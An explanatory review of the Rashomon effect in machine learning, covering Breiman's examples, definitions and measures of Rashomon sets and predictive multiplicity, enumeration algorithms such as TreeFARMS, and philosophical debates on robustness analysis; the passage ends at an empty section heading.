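# The Rashomon effect in machine learning: is agreement across many near-equally accurate models evidence that a finding is real?

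## Many models that fit the same data equally well

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same dataset about equally well. It matters most to people who want to learn more from a model than its predictions, such as which factors are associated with a disease, because two models with almost the same accuracy can use different factors. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

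Sometimes all the near-equally accurate models an analyst can find share a feature, such as a predicted risk that rises with age. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that risk really does rise with age. The answer depends largely on why so many models fit the data well and on what "really" means.

A model is a rule that turns inputs, such as age and blood pressure, into a prediction of an outcome. The model class is the set of candidate models the analyst allows, for example all decision trees with at most eight leaves. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each leaf is an end point with a prediction attached. The loss measures how badly a model's predictions miss the observed outcomes. Training, or fitting, means searching the class for a model with low loss on one set of cases, the training data. A flexible model can achieve low loss on the training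 data just by fitting chance patterns in them, so analysts hold back other cases, the test data, and measure the loss again on those.

### Breiman's examples

Breiman estimated that 98% of his fellow statisticians assumed a model of the process that produced their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature from the coefficients. He objected that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". One of his main reasons was that many different models can fit the same data equally well.

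Breiman's simplest case is linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Choosing five inputs from 30 gives about 140,000 possible sets. The usual measure of error is the residual sum of squares, which adds up the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes. Breiman wrote that many of the competing equations generally come within 1% of the lowest value. He printed three, which use inputs 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; inputs 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and inputs 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only input 8 appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. Breiman named no dataset for these equations, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish how common it is.

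The other examples come from his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

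In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks. Within each pool, they varied only the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). On a standard set of clothing images, 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights averaged about 93% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On tables of measurements, varying the starting weights usually left fewer networks that performed nearly as well as the best one than varying the data order did. Those few often disagreed more in their predictions, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

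Models can also disagree about which inputs matter because some inputs carry much the same information. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron studied the records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 inputs and survival as the outcome. They drew 500 bootstrap samples (each a random redraw of the patients, with repeats allowed) and selected the important inputs afresh each time. None of the four inputs chosen in the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take that original selection too seriously. Breiman later reanalysed the records with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its error rate was 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Inputs 12 and 17 stood out as important in the forest. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and the two together did no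 better. They were surrogates for each other, so a model that contained one gained little from adding the other, and each looked dispensable when counted separately.

Efron was not quite persuaded, in the discussion printed with Breiman's paper. He noted that input 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the bootstrap samples, but input 19 alone had appeared in 59%. The surrogate explanation accounts for why 12 and 17 looked weak, but it does not show that they are clearly more important than 19.

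Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac, another discussant, had seen the effect in business. Every scorecard he built with between 27 and 36 customer characteristics performed the same on his test sample. He suspected that if an input is important in one accurate model, one could build an equally accurate model without it. He jokingly called this kind of claim a "theorem", but if he was right, few inputs would be indispensable to every good model when there are enough inputs to choose from.

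### The Rashomon set

To ask what good models have in common, one has to say which models are good. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a definition that most later work follows in some form:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

Here F is the model class, f is any model in it, L is the loss, and f_ref is a reference model. The tolerance ε is how much worse than the reference a model can be and still count as equally good. The Rashomon set R(ε) contains every model in F within this tolerance. If the best five-input regression has a residual sum of squares of 500 and the analyst accepts anything within 1%, then ε is 5 and the set contains every five-input regression with a residual sum of squares of at most 505.

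The reference is often the best model in the class, but it can be another model, such as one already in use. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a flowchart that a hospital emergency room already uses to predict the severity of an injury. The analyst chooses the reference, F and ε, and these choices affect any claim that "all good models agree". Raising ε, or widening F while keeping the reference fixed, can add models to the set but cannot remove any. A pattern common to every straight-line model within 1% of the best may therefore not hold in every model once curves are allowed or the margin is raised to 2%.

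The same formula defines two sets, depending on the loss. In the population version, L is the expected loss over everyone the model could apply to, which no analyst can compute. In the sample version, L is the average loss on the cases at hand. A model can belong to only one of these sets, because some models do well on a particular sample by luck. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time will score between about 77.5% and 82.5% on most random test sets of 1,000 cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that networks for one breast-ultrasound task differed in accuracy by up to 16%, yet statistical tests found no evidence of a real difference in quality for most of the networks in the study. A good score on the validation data, which analysts use to choose between models, was also a poor guide to the score on the test data.

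Nobody can list all the good neural networks of a given design, so Apicella and colleagues work with an "empirical Rashomon set", the models of near-equal accuracy among the 100 they trained. Fisher and colleagues use the same phrase for every model in the class with low enough loss on the sample, including models nobody has fitted. Keeping the phrase for trained models is clearer. Even when 100 trained networks agree, there may be an equally accurate network that disagrees with them and that the training procedure never reaches.

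### Why so many models fit

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes by what would make the multiplicity go away.

Statistical causes of this multiplicity are small samples and noise, which is variation in the outcome that the recorded inputs cannot account for. Someone who has been to a café four times cannot say whether the queue depends on the weather or the day of the week, but after a year of visits they can. More data of the same kind reduce this multiplicity, and with unlimited data it disappears. Noise also acts indirectly, according to Parikh, who draws on work by Lesia Semenova and colleagues. It makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models do worse on new cases than on their training data. Analysts therefore use simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of the models tends to perform almost as well as the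 best one.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes how Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some with information on cables from the 1880s. No complex method improved on logistic regression. Rudin expects less multiplicity in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, because the correct answer for a given picture is always the same.

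Collecting more cases of the same kind does not remove structural causes. For example, if an office worker gets headaches on working days and always takes the same bus to work, ten years of diary entries will not show whether the bus or the office is to blame, but a few weeks of walking to work might. In data analysis, the cause is usually a variable that nobody recorded. Parikh also gives a case in which every variable is recorded. Suppose X and Z are related, but the relation disappears among cases with the same value of Y. This pattern could come from a chain, in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, or from a fork, in which Y affects both X and Z. Changing X would change Z in the chain but not in the fork, and no amount of passive observation of the three variables can distinguish the two.

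Parikh also counts the shape of the loss as structural. The loss of a neural network has many low points of about the same depth, and they remain when the data grow. Some of these low points represent the same function, because the k units in a layer can be ordered in k! ways, and reordering them changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

Procedural causes of multiplicity come from how the analyst searches for a model and which models the analyst allows. Searches that start from different random weights, and stop early or run out of computing time, can end at different models with nearly the same accuracy. If the chosen model class leaves out the right model, several wrong ones may come equally close to it. A longer search or a broader class would reduce the multiplicity, but this is often impractical.

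These categories overlap. Breiman's 32 solutions exist because of the shape of the loss, but the random start determined which one each run reached, and Parikh concedes that clean attribution is difficult. Still, the division is as useful for interpreting agreement as for interpreting disagreement. If a pattern appears in networks trained from 100 different sets of starting weights, it doesn't depend on any particular set. But we can't infer anything about an unrecorded variable from this agreement, because none of the 100 networks had access to it.

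Models can also agree because their developers share habits. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, that developers make many choices by convention, such as using a popular architecture or default settings without checking whether they suit the problem. Models from different developers then behave alike for reasons that have little to do with the world.

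### What a finding can be about

The claim "risk rises with age" can describe one fitted model, the sample, the population the sample came from, or causes in the world. It can be true of one of these and false of another.

If researchers fit a straight line to illness risk by age and it slopes upward, the model gives a 30-year-old a higher risk than a 20-year-old, because the line has the same slope at every age. But people of 20 and 30 in the survey may have fallen ill equally often, in which case the difference exists only in the model.

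Or the records do show a clear rise, but the researchers recruited people in clinics, and older people with the infection are more likely to go to one than younger people. The finding is true of the sample, but there may be no rise in the country as a whole.

Now suppose the rise in illness after 45 is real across the whole country. Growing older might still have no effect. If the country began vaccinating infants in 1980, a person born in 1985 would have the same low risk at 30 and at 60. Year of birth would then be a confounder, a cause of both the input and the outcome, because it determines a person's age in 2025 and whether they got the vaccine. It would be wrong to interpret the finding as an effect of ageing, even though it correctly describes the population.

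Test data can expose a model that has memorised its training cases, but test cases from the same clinics in the same year have the same gaps as the training cases. Hoadley had a better check, three more test samples taken one, two and three years later, and he called such samples rare.

Breiman described a university study that regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had first asked whether the data could answer the question, though he did not claim that there was no discrimination.

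### The dispute

Some researchers see having many good models as a resource. Breiman suggested averaging over competing models as a partial remedy, and in his rejoinder he held that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith its important variables deserve. Fisher and colleagues, who studied the whole set of good models, wrote that their class of models may not contain the process that produced the data, but one may hope that some well-performing model gives a variable the same importance as that process does. If so, the true importance lies between the lowest and highest values in the set, and whatever holds for every value in that range holds for the true importance too. This argument depends heavily on an assumption about what the set contains, which good predictions alone do not establish.

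Rudin recommends finding many good models on many bootstrap samples of the data, then using them to estimate how important each variable is in the process that generated the data. A pattern that holds across both models and samples is unlikely to be a quirk of any one model or sample. Rudin holds that this method can give causal information about the variables "fairly reliably", without assuming a form for the process. But Rudin also remarks that past crimes help predict future crimes without causing them. A variable can be important in every accurate model without being a cause, so causal inference needs more than accuracy and agreement between models.

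The opposing view is that all these models are fitted to the same data and so share its errors and ambiguities. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares multiplicity to a causal question that the available data cannot settle. When contradictory causal models fit the observations equally well, D'Amour writes, averaging them rarely gives the right answer. D'Amour also doubts that greater accuracy brings a model closer to how nature works. Image classifiers became far more accurate after Breiman wrote, often by exploiting "shortcut" features that people cannot see or would not rely on. D'Amour recommends testing models for specific behaviour, using knowledge of the subject, and collecting better data.

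In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, a rereading of Breiman's paper, Recht (2026) argues that anyone who looks for an explanation inside a predictive model has only the data behind its predictions. Ruling out explanations requires new data, and the quick way to get it is to intervene and see what happens. Recht does not discuss near-equally accurate models, but the argument applies directly to them, because fitting more models to the same dataset adds no new observations.

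D'Amour grants that averaging helps with stability and often improves predictions, and agreement across many models is a fair reason to think that no single analyst's arbitrary choice produced a result. The two sides disagree about whether such agreement is also evidence about causes. In the vaccination example, researchers could resample the 2025 survey a thousand times and fit every kind of model to it, and all the accurate ones would show risk rising at about age 45, but a second survey in 2035 would show the rise at 55.

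## How multiplicity and agreement are measured

Claiming that all accurate models of a dataset agree requires a way to find those models and a way to measure their agreement. Existing measures include the number of good models, the spread of their predictions for one person, and how heavily they rely on a given input. All of these depend on the tolerance, the model class and the loss, so an analyst can raise or lower the measured agreement by changing those choices, without collecting new data.

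### Size

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measured the size of the Rashomon set as a share of the model class:

Rashomon ratio = V(R(ε)) / V(F)

V stands for volume. For a finite list of equally weighted models, V is a count, so a class of 10,000 trees with 50 within the tolerance has a ratio of 0.5%. For models with continuous coefficients, V is the volume of a region in the space of possible coefficients. In both cases, the ratio is the chance that a model drawn at random from the class is within the tolerance.

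The ratio can be the same whether the good models are near copies of each other or work in quite different ways, so a high ratio does not mean that they disagree. For linear regression fitted by least squares, Semenova and colleagues showed that the volume of the Rashomon set depends on the inputs and not on the outcomes, so it gives no information about how the outcome varies with the inputs.

Counts can also mislead because two trees may apply the same tests in a different order and make the same prediction for every possible case. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrote the trees in the Rashomon sets of four datasets in a standard logical form and found that a substantial number had identical logic. A million agreeing trees may therefore represent far fewer distinct rules. Semenova and colleagues also defined a "pattern" version of the ratio, which counts distinct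 sets of predictions instead of models.

### Predictions

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline classifier h₀, normally the most accurate one, and count the people whose yes-or-no prediction would change under another model in the Rashomon set. They count in two ways:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

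Here n is the number of people, xᵢ holds the inputs for person i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good model gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the analyst replaced the baseline with one other good model.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict which of ten patients will return within a month. Classifier A is the baseline, and the tolerance is one more error than A makes on the ten patients.

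| Patient | Came back? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 9 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
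| Errors | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Differences from A | | – | 2 | 2 | 3 |

D differs from A on three patients, more than B or C does, so the discrepancy is 30%. The predictions for patients 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 each change under at least one of the three competitors, so the ambiguity is 50%. All four classifiers agree on the other five patients, including patient 10, whom they all get wrong.

The gap between discrepancy and ambiguity can be wider. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and four linear classifiers, each 75% accurate. Any two of the classifiers differ on 50 people, but no one gets the same prediction from all four, so the discrepancy is 50% and the ambiguity is 100%.

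If two yes-or-no predictions for the same person differ, one of them must be wrong. Marx and colleagues use this to prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. If the baseline is wrong about 2% of people and the tolerance is one percentage point, no good model can disagree with it about more than 5% of people. Any two very accurate models must therefore agree about most people, however differently they work inside. The limit does not apply to ambiguity, because each additional model can contradict the baseline about different people.

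Many models output a risk instead of a yes or no. For these, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, defined the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any good model gives a person:

range(x) = [ min over g in R(ε) of g(x), max over g in R(ε) of g(x) ]

Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an example of two models that have almost the same loss (0.41 and 0.42) and make the same yes-or-no predictions, although one gives a person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives that person 40.0%. The yes-or-no version of ambiguity would miss this conflict. They therefore count a prediction as conflicting when the risk changes by at least δ, a threshold the user chooses because a gap that matters in a clinic may not matter elsewhere.

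Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate conflict too. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same, but they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, proposed a measure that works on the scores themselves and on any number of classes:

capacity(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w, min over q, of Σ w(h) · KL(h(x) ‖ q)

For one person, each model h outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far that list is from a central list q. The minimum over q gives the smallest average distance to the models' outputs, and the maximum over w, the weights on the models, makes that distance as large as possible. The capacity is 1 if every good model gives the same probabilities. It reaches c, the number of classes, if for each class some good model gives that class probability 1.

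Hsu and Calmon compare three models that give a class probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 with two models that give it 0.85 and 0.10. The first group has a capacity of about 1.01 and the second about 1.37, although the second has fewer models. They warn that capacity can look small even when scores differ a lot. They also prove that for any one person, at most c models account for the whole spread, where c is the number of classes. With two classes, these are the models that give that person the lowest and highest scores.

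### Explanations

Two models can agree on every prediction and still use different inputs. Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model f relies on an input X by scrambling it:

MR(f) = loss of f with X scrambled / ordinary loss of f

Scrambling gives each person the value of X from another, randomly chosen person and leaves the outcome and the other inputs unchanged. X keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about the outcome. A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Values below 1 are possible if, for example, a model's predictions increase with X when the outcome decreases with it.

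Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [ min over f in R(ε) of MR(f), max over f in R(ε) of MR(f) ]

Every good model relies on the input if MCR₋ is well above 1, and none relies on it much if MCR₊ is close to 1. Suppose the hospital's classifiers A, B, C and D have reliances on age of 1.5, 1.2, 2.0 and 1.0. The range is 1.0 to 2.0. C relies heavily on age and D doesn't rely on it at all, so we can't say that every good model uses it. Surrogates such as inputs 12 and 17 in Breiman's hepatitis data tend to produce wide ranges.

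The measure does not show the direction of an effect. A model in which risk rises with age and one in which it falls could rely on age equally, so an analyst who wants to claim that risk rises with age in every good model has to check the direction separately. Scrambling can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of the measure, which captures how much a model relies on information in X that the other inputs do not supply.

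### Listing every good tree

All these definitions refer to the whole Rashomon set, which analysts can rarely write down. Decision trees are one of the few exceptions. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm that lists the entire set for trees with few leaves. There are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less on just ten yes-or-no inputs, so the algorithm has to rule them out in large groups. It works as follows:

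1. An existing algorithm finds the tree with the lowest objective, which is the share of cases the tree misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each leaf.
2. TreeFARMS multiplies this objective by 1 + ε to get a threshold. (The tolerance is a percentage here, not a fixed amount.) If the best objective is 0.20 and ε is 5%, the threshold is 0.21.
3. The search builds trees from the top down. For each unfinished tree it computes the lowest objective that any completion could reach. This bound adds up the errors in the finished leaves, the leaf penalties, and the errors no tree could avoid because cases with identical inputs had different outcomes. If the bound is above the threshold, the search drops the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it. With λ at 0.01, a tree that has three leaves and already misclassifies 19% of the cases has a bound of at least 0.22, so it goes.
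4. Every split leaves two smaller problems, one for the cases on each side. The same group of cases comes up in many trees, so TreeFARMS solves each such problem once and keeps the answer.
5. To assemble the full trees, it joins left and right subtrees whenever their objectives add up to no more than the threshold. Errors come in whole cases, so huge numbers of trees tie, and storing tied trees together saves most of the memory.

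On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in about 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones. Methods that refit trees to random subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues concluded that the usual methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set, and said they could not have known this without the full list.

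An analyst who has the full list of trees can compute model class reliance exactly or check a claim of unanimity tree by tree. Some lists are too long to store, such as the 10¹² trees that a tolerance of 15% gave for a dataset on reoffending. But TreeFARMS can sample trees uniformly from its compressed record, and in the TreeFARMS paper's tests, a quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the range of reliance.

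Later algorithms relax some of these limits. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order from best to worst and can stop after a chosen number, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a tolerance. The algorithm is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS but still can't handle large problems. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) doesn't guarantee finding every model in the set, but it recovers nearly all of them on much larger datasets.

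### Searching for the extremes

Ambiguity, discrepancy and model class reliance depend only on the most extreme models in the set, so an analyst can search for those directly. For discrepancy, Marx and colleagues use a solver to find the linear classifier that disagrees most with the baseline while staying within the tolerance. For ambiguity, they fit a separate classifier for each person, the most accurate one that is forced to contradict the baseline about that person. The person counts toward ambiguity if this classifier's error is within the tolerance. Each fit gives the lowest error at which that person's prediction can flip, so the same fits give the ambiguity for every tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds.

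Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapt the method to predicted risks. They fit the best logistic regression among those that give a person a risk of at least, say, 40%, and check whether its loss is still acceptable.

Such searches work when a solver can prove that it has found the optimum. For classes such as neural networks, nobody can guarantee finding even the single best model. Fisher and colleagues describe computing model class reliance exactly for these classes as an open problem.

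### Sampling neural networks

For neural networks, researchers make do with an empirical Rashomon set. The simplest way to get one is to retrain the network from different random starting weights.

Hsu and Calmon instead start from one trained network. For a given person and class, they adjust the network's weights step by step to raise that class's score, and stop when the overall loss exceeds the tolerance. Doing this for each class gives a small group of models chosen to disagree about that person. In their experiments, these models gave higher capacities than 100 networks trained from different random starts.

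*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) avoids most of the training by making many variants of one trained network. It randomly switches off some of the network's weights or multiplies them by random noise. The variants with acceptable loss form the empirical Rashomon set. The dropout rate has to be low enough that many variants qualify, and the paper derives how the rate affects the loss for a form of linear regression and for simple networks. The method ran 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives.

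All of these collections are subsets of the Rashomon set, and a maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. If a search in the hospital example had found only A and B, the estimated ambiguity would be 20%, from patients 4 and 5, instead of 50%. Finding C and D as well could only raise the estimate. The dropout paper therefore treats the collection that shows more disagreement as the better approximation.

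Fitting a sample of models can greatly understate multiplicity. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to data on rearrests and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Their exact search over all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. They recommend quick checks like the first for detecting conflict, but warn that these "should not be used to certify the absence of multiplicity".

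A sample of models can therefore disprove a claim about every good model, but it cannot prove one. For example, a single good network in which risk falls with age disproves the claim that risk rises with age in every good network. But even if risk did not rise with age in 3% of the good networks that a training procedure produces, there would still be about a 5% chance that 100 independent runs included none of them.

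This reasoning applies only to measures based on extremes. The review by Ganesh and colleagues lists others, such as the standard deviation of scores, that can rise or fall as the set shrinks. In the hospital example, two classifiers picked at random differ on 2.5 patients on average, but a search that found only A and D would give 3. The reasoning also requires that every model found belongs to the set. Marx and colleagues point out that analysts who select models by a convenient substitute for the error rate can overestimate multiplicity as well as underestimate it.

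### Choosing the tolerance

Researchers often set the tolerance ε by convention, for example at 1%. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a study of explanation methods, used 15%, a midpoint in the range of values tried. On a housing dataset, this admitted 16 models, all from one family (boosting, which builds a model by adding many small trees), so any agreement among them is agreement within that family. On a wine dataset, it admitted 27 models from two families.

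There are more principled ways to choose the tolerance ε. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends tracking accuracy on held-out data as the set grows. In its example, accuracy improved until ε reached 0.016 and then declined, so the paper used 0.016. Marx and colleagues suggest making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing ε on a confidence interval around the best model's loss. The interval's width usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases.

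*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* sets the tolerance at the point where a network's error rate becomes statistically distinguishable from the best one, following a framework by Paes and colleagues. The researchers computed a 95% confidence interval for the lowest error rate among 50 trained networks, then found the smallest higher error rate whose own interval did not overlap it. Networks with an error rate below this cut-off count as equally good. For one design tested on 156 breast-ultrasound images, the best error was 9.6% and the cut-off was 21.8%. With 3,421 images of blood cells, the best error was 0.7% and the cut-off was 1.4%.

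This ties the tolerance to what the data can distinguish, but which models count as near-equal still depends on the test used. The researchers acknowledge that comparing intervals is not a formal test and can miss small real differences. They also tried McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images and considers only the images that exactly one of them gets right. For one network design on abdominal scans, the interval method admitted 48 of the 50 networks. Under McNemar's test on the test images, only six of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the best.

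*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) treats membership of the set as uncertain and constructs two sets from the data. At a chosen level of confidence, the inner set contains only models that truly belong, and the outer set contains all that do, for every tolerance at once. This requires a list of candidate models fixed in advance. An analyst who finds a pattern in every model of the outer set could then claim, at that confidence, that every truly good model on the list has it. (Guarantees of this kind for finite samples are a subject of their own.)

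*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, as a dataset grows, the average model in a Rashomon set gets close to the lowest accuracy the tolerance allows. If the best possible accuracy is 90% and the tolerance is two points, most models in the set are close to 88% accurate. An average over the set, or a vote among its members, then mainly reflects the worst models the analyst was willing to accept.

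If the hospital in the example tightens its tolerance to allow no extra errors, D drops out. Ambiguity falls from 50% to 30%, and the remaining classifiers agree on seven of the ten patients instead of five. The lowest reliance on age rises from 1.0 to 1.2, so the claim "every good model uses age" becomes true, even though the data have not changed. With the statistical rule, the tolerance would shrink only if the hospital collected more cases.

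### Choosing the class and the loss

Limiting the model class can have the same effect. If the hospital bans an input that only C and D use, A and B remain, ambiguity falls to 20%, and both classifiers rely on age again.

Sometimes a technical detail limits which models a search can find. TreeFARMS accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so an analyst has to replace age with questions such as "over 45?". *ArborEnum* (2026) lists trees that can split a continuous input at any value. In its experiments, a coarse set of questions could miss many good trees, important inputs and conflicting predictions. An analyst who relied on the coarse set would have overstated how much the good models agree.

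Widening the model class does not always increase disagreement, because the best model may improve and so raise the accuracy that other models must reach to be included. Marx and colleagues' four linear classifiers conflict because the outcome is positive when exactly one of two features is present, a rule that no linear classifier can represent. A tree with four leaves represents it perfectly. If the analyst allows such trees and sets the tolerance at zero, only models that classify all 100 people correctly remain, so they agree on every person.

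The Rashomon ratio can mislead when the model class changes. Semenova and colleagues tested increasingly large model classes on 52 datasets. At first, the best model improved while the ratio stayed level or grew. Then the ratio fell while the best model hardly improved. If the best loss stays the same, the larger class still contains all the earlier good models, so the falling ratio means only that the class grew faster than the number of good models in it.

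The choice of loss also matters. On one dataset with unequal classes, Xin and colleagues found that the tree with the best overall accuracy had no splits, so it used no inputs and predicted the same outcome for everybody. When they used balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, the best tree had six leaves and therefore used at least one input.

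## Philosophical arguments about agreement between models

Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about whether agreement between models is evidence about the world. Robustness analysis is their term for checking whether a result still holds when the models or methods used to reach it change. Most of their examples come from ecology, economics and climate science, where researchers choose a model's assumptions and work out what follows. Much of a machine-learning model's content comes from data instead, but the main arguments still apply.

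The debate began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the biologist Richard Levins. Levins observed that every workable model of a population simplifies, so it is often unclear whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem. He summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers still quote.

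Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He reached this conclusion using three models. One has two distinct environments, another has a continuous range of environments, and the third follows the inheritance of a single gene.

He also described an agreement that he did not trust. A standard equation for population growth is

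dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can grow, and K is the number the environment can support. In this model, a higher r leads to a smaller average population. The same result holds in a quite different model, with many species of predators and prey. But Levins pointed out that a high r in these models also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended r to mean and which may not be true of real species. If we subtract a term px for extra deaths, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The two models had agreed because they shared a questionable feature.

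The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) used a calculation to show why agreement between methods should count as evidence. If n methods each have a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is pⁿ. Three methods that each mislead 20% of the time would all do so only 0.8% of the time. But if all three fail for the same reason, the probability is still 20%. Researchers therefore cannot apply the formula to models trained on the same data without measuring how often those models err together.

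### What agreement between false models proves

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that the value of agreement depends on what we know about the models. Suppose three people guess that a house contains exactly six, seven and eight people. All three guesses imply that there are more than five, but the value of that agreement depends on what we know about the guesses.

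A result that follows from every model in a set is true if one of the models is true, even if we don't know which one. For example, if several people guess how many people are in a house, every guess is above five, and one guess is right, then there must be more than five people in the house. Fisher and colleagues' argument about variable importance has this form. It depends on the containment assumption, which is that the Rashomon set includes a model that matches the data-generating process (whatever in the world produced the data) in the respect at issue. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows logically, but Levins's models would no longer all be "lies".

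If we know that all three guesses are wrong, their agreement gives us no reason to believe that there are more than five people, since there could be two or twenty.

Finally, we may not know whether any of the guesses is right. Orzack and Sober saw no clear reason to trust a shared result in this case either, because it may reflect something the models have in common rather than a fact about the world. Still, if every guess is above five and there is a 60% chance that one of them is right, there is at least a 60% chance that the house holds more than five people. The 60% has to come from what we know about the guessers.

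Orzack and Sober also questioned whether Levins's models are "independent". Levins required them to share a biological assumption, so when one model gives a result, we should expect the next one to give it too. The models are not logically independent either. If one assumes that animals mate at random and another that like mates with like, then if one is true, the other is false. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes Orzack and Sober's conclusion that robustness "lacks proper definition". Levins may have been claiming less than they supposed. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he cared about keeping modelling going and was not proposing a method to guarantee true results.

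Michael Weisberg (2006) replied by narrowing the claim. His main example is the Volterra principle, which says that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators than before. The many models that imply this differ in their details, but in all of them prey help predators to multiply and predators reduce the number of prey. Weisberg concluded that if two species affect each other in this way, then, other things being equal, the poison will have this effect. Biologists have to find out by observation whether the species in a particular sea do affect each other in this way. He later wrote that robustness analysis "does not itself bestow confirmation".

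Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni (2010) defended a similar practice in economics. Economists often include false assumptions only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when they replace one of these, it did not depend on that assumption, so the check protects them from one kind of error. The three philosophers also required a form of independence, which they set out in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*. Before a modeller does any derivations, their confidence that a result follows from the core assumptions plus one simplification should be independent of their confidence that it follows from the core assumptions plus another.

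Margherita Harris argued in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies* (2021) that this condition fails. Both derivations use the same core, so success with one simplification should make us expect success with the other.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) made a related objection. Replacing simplifications one at a time removes only some of them, and the models still share others that are false or that nobody can check. These shared assumptions could explain the agreement between the models. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis can help scientists discover hypotheses but not justify them.

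### Ruling out rival explanations

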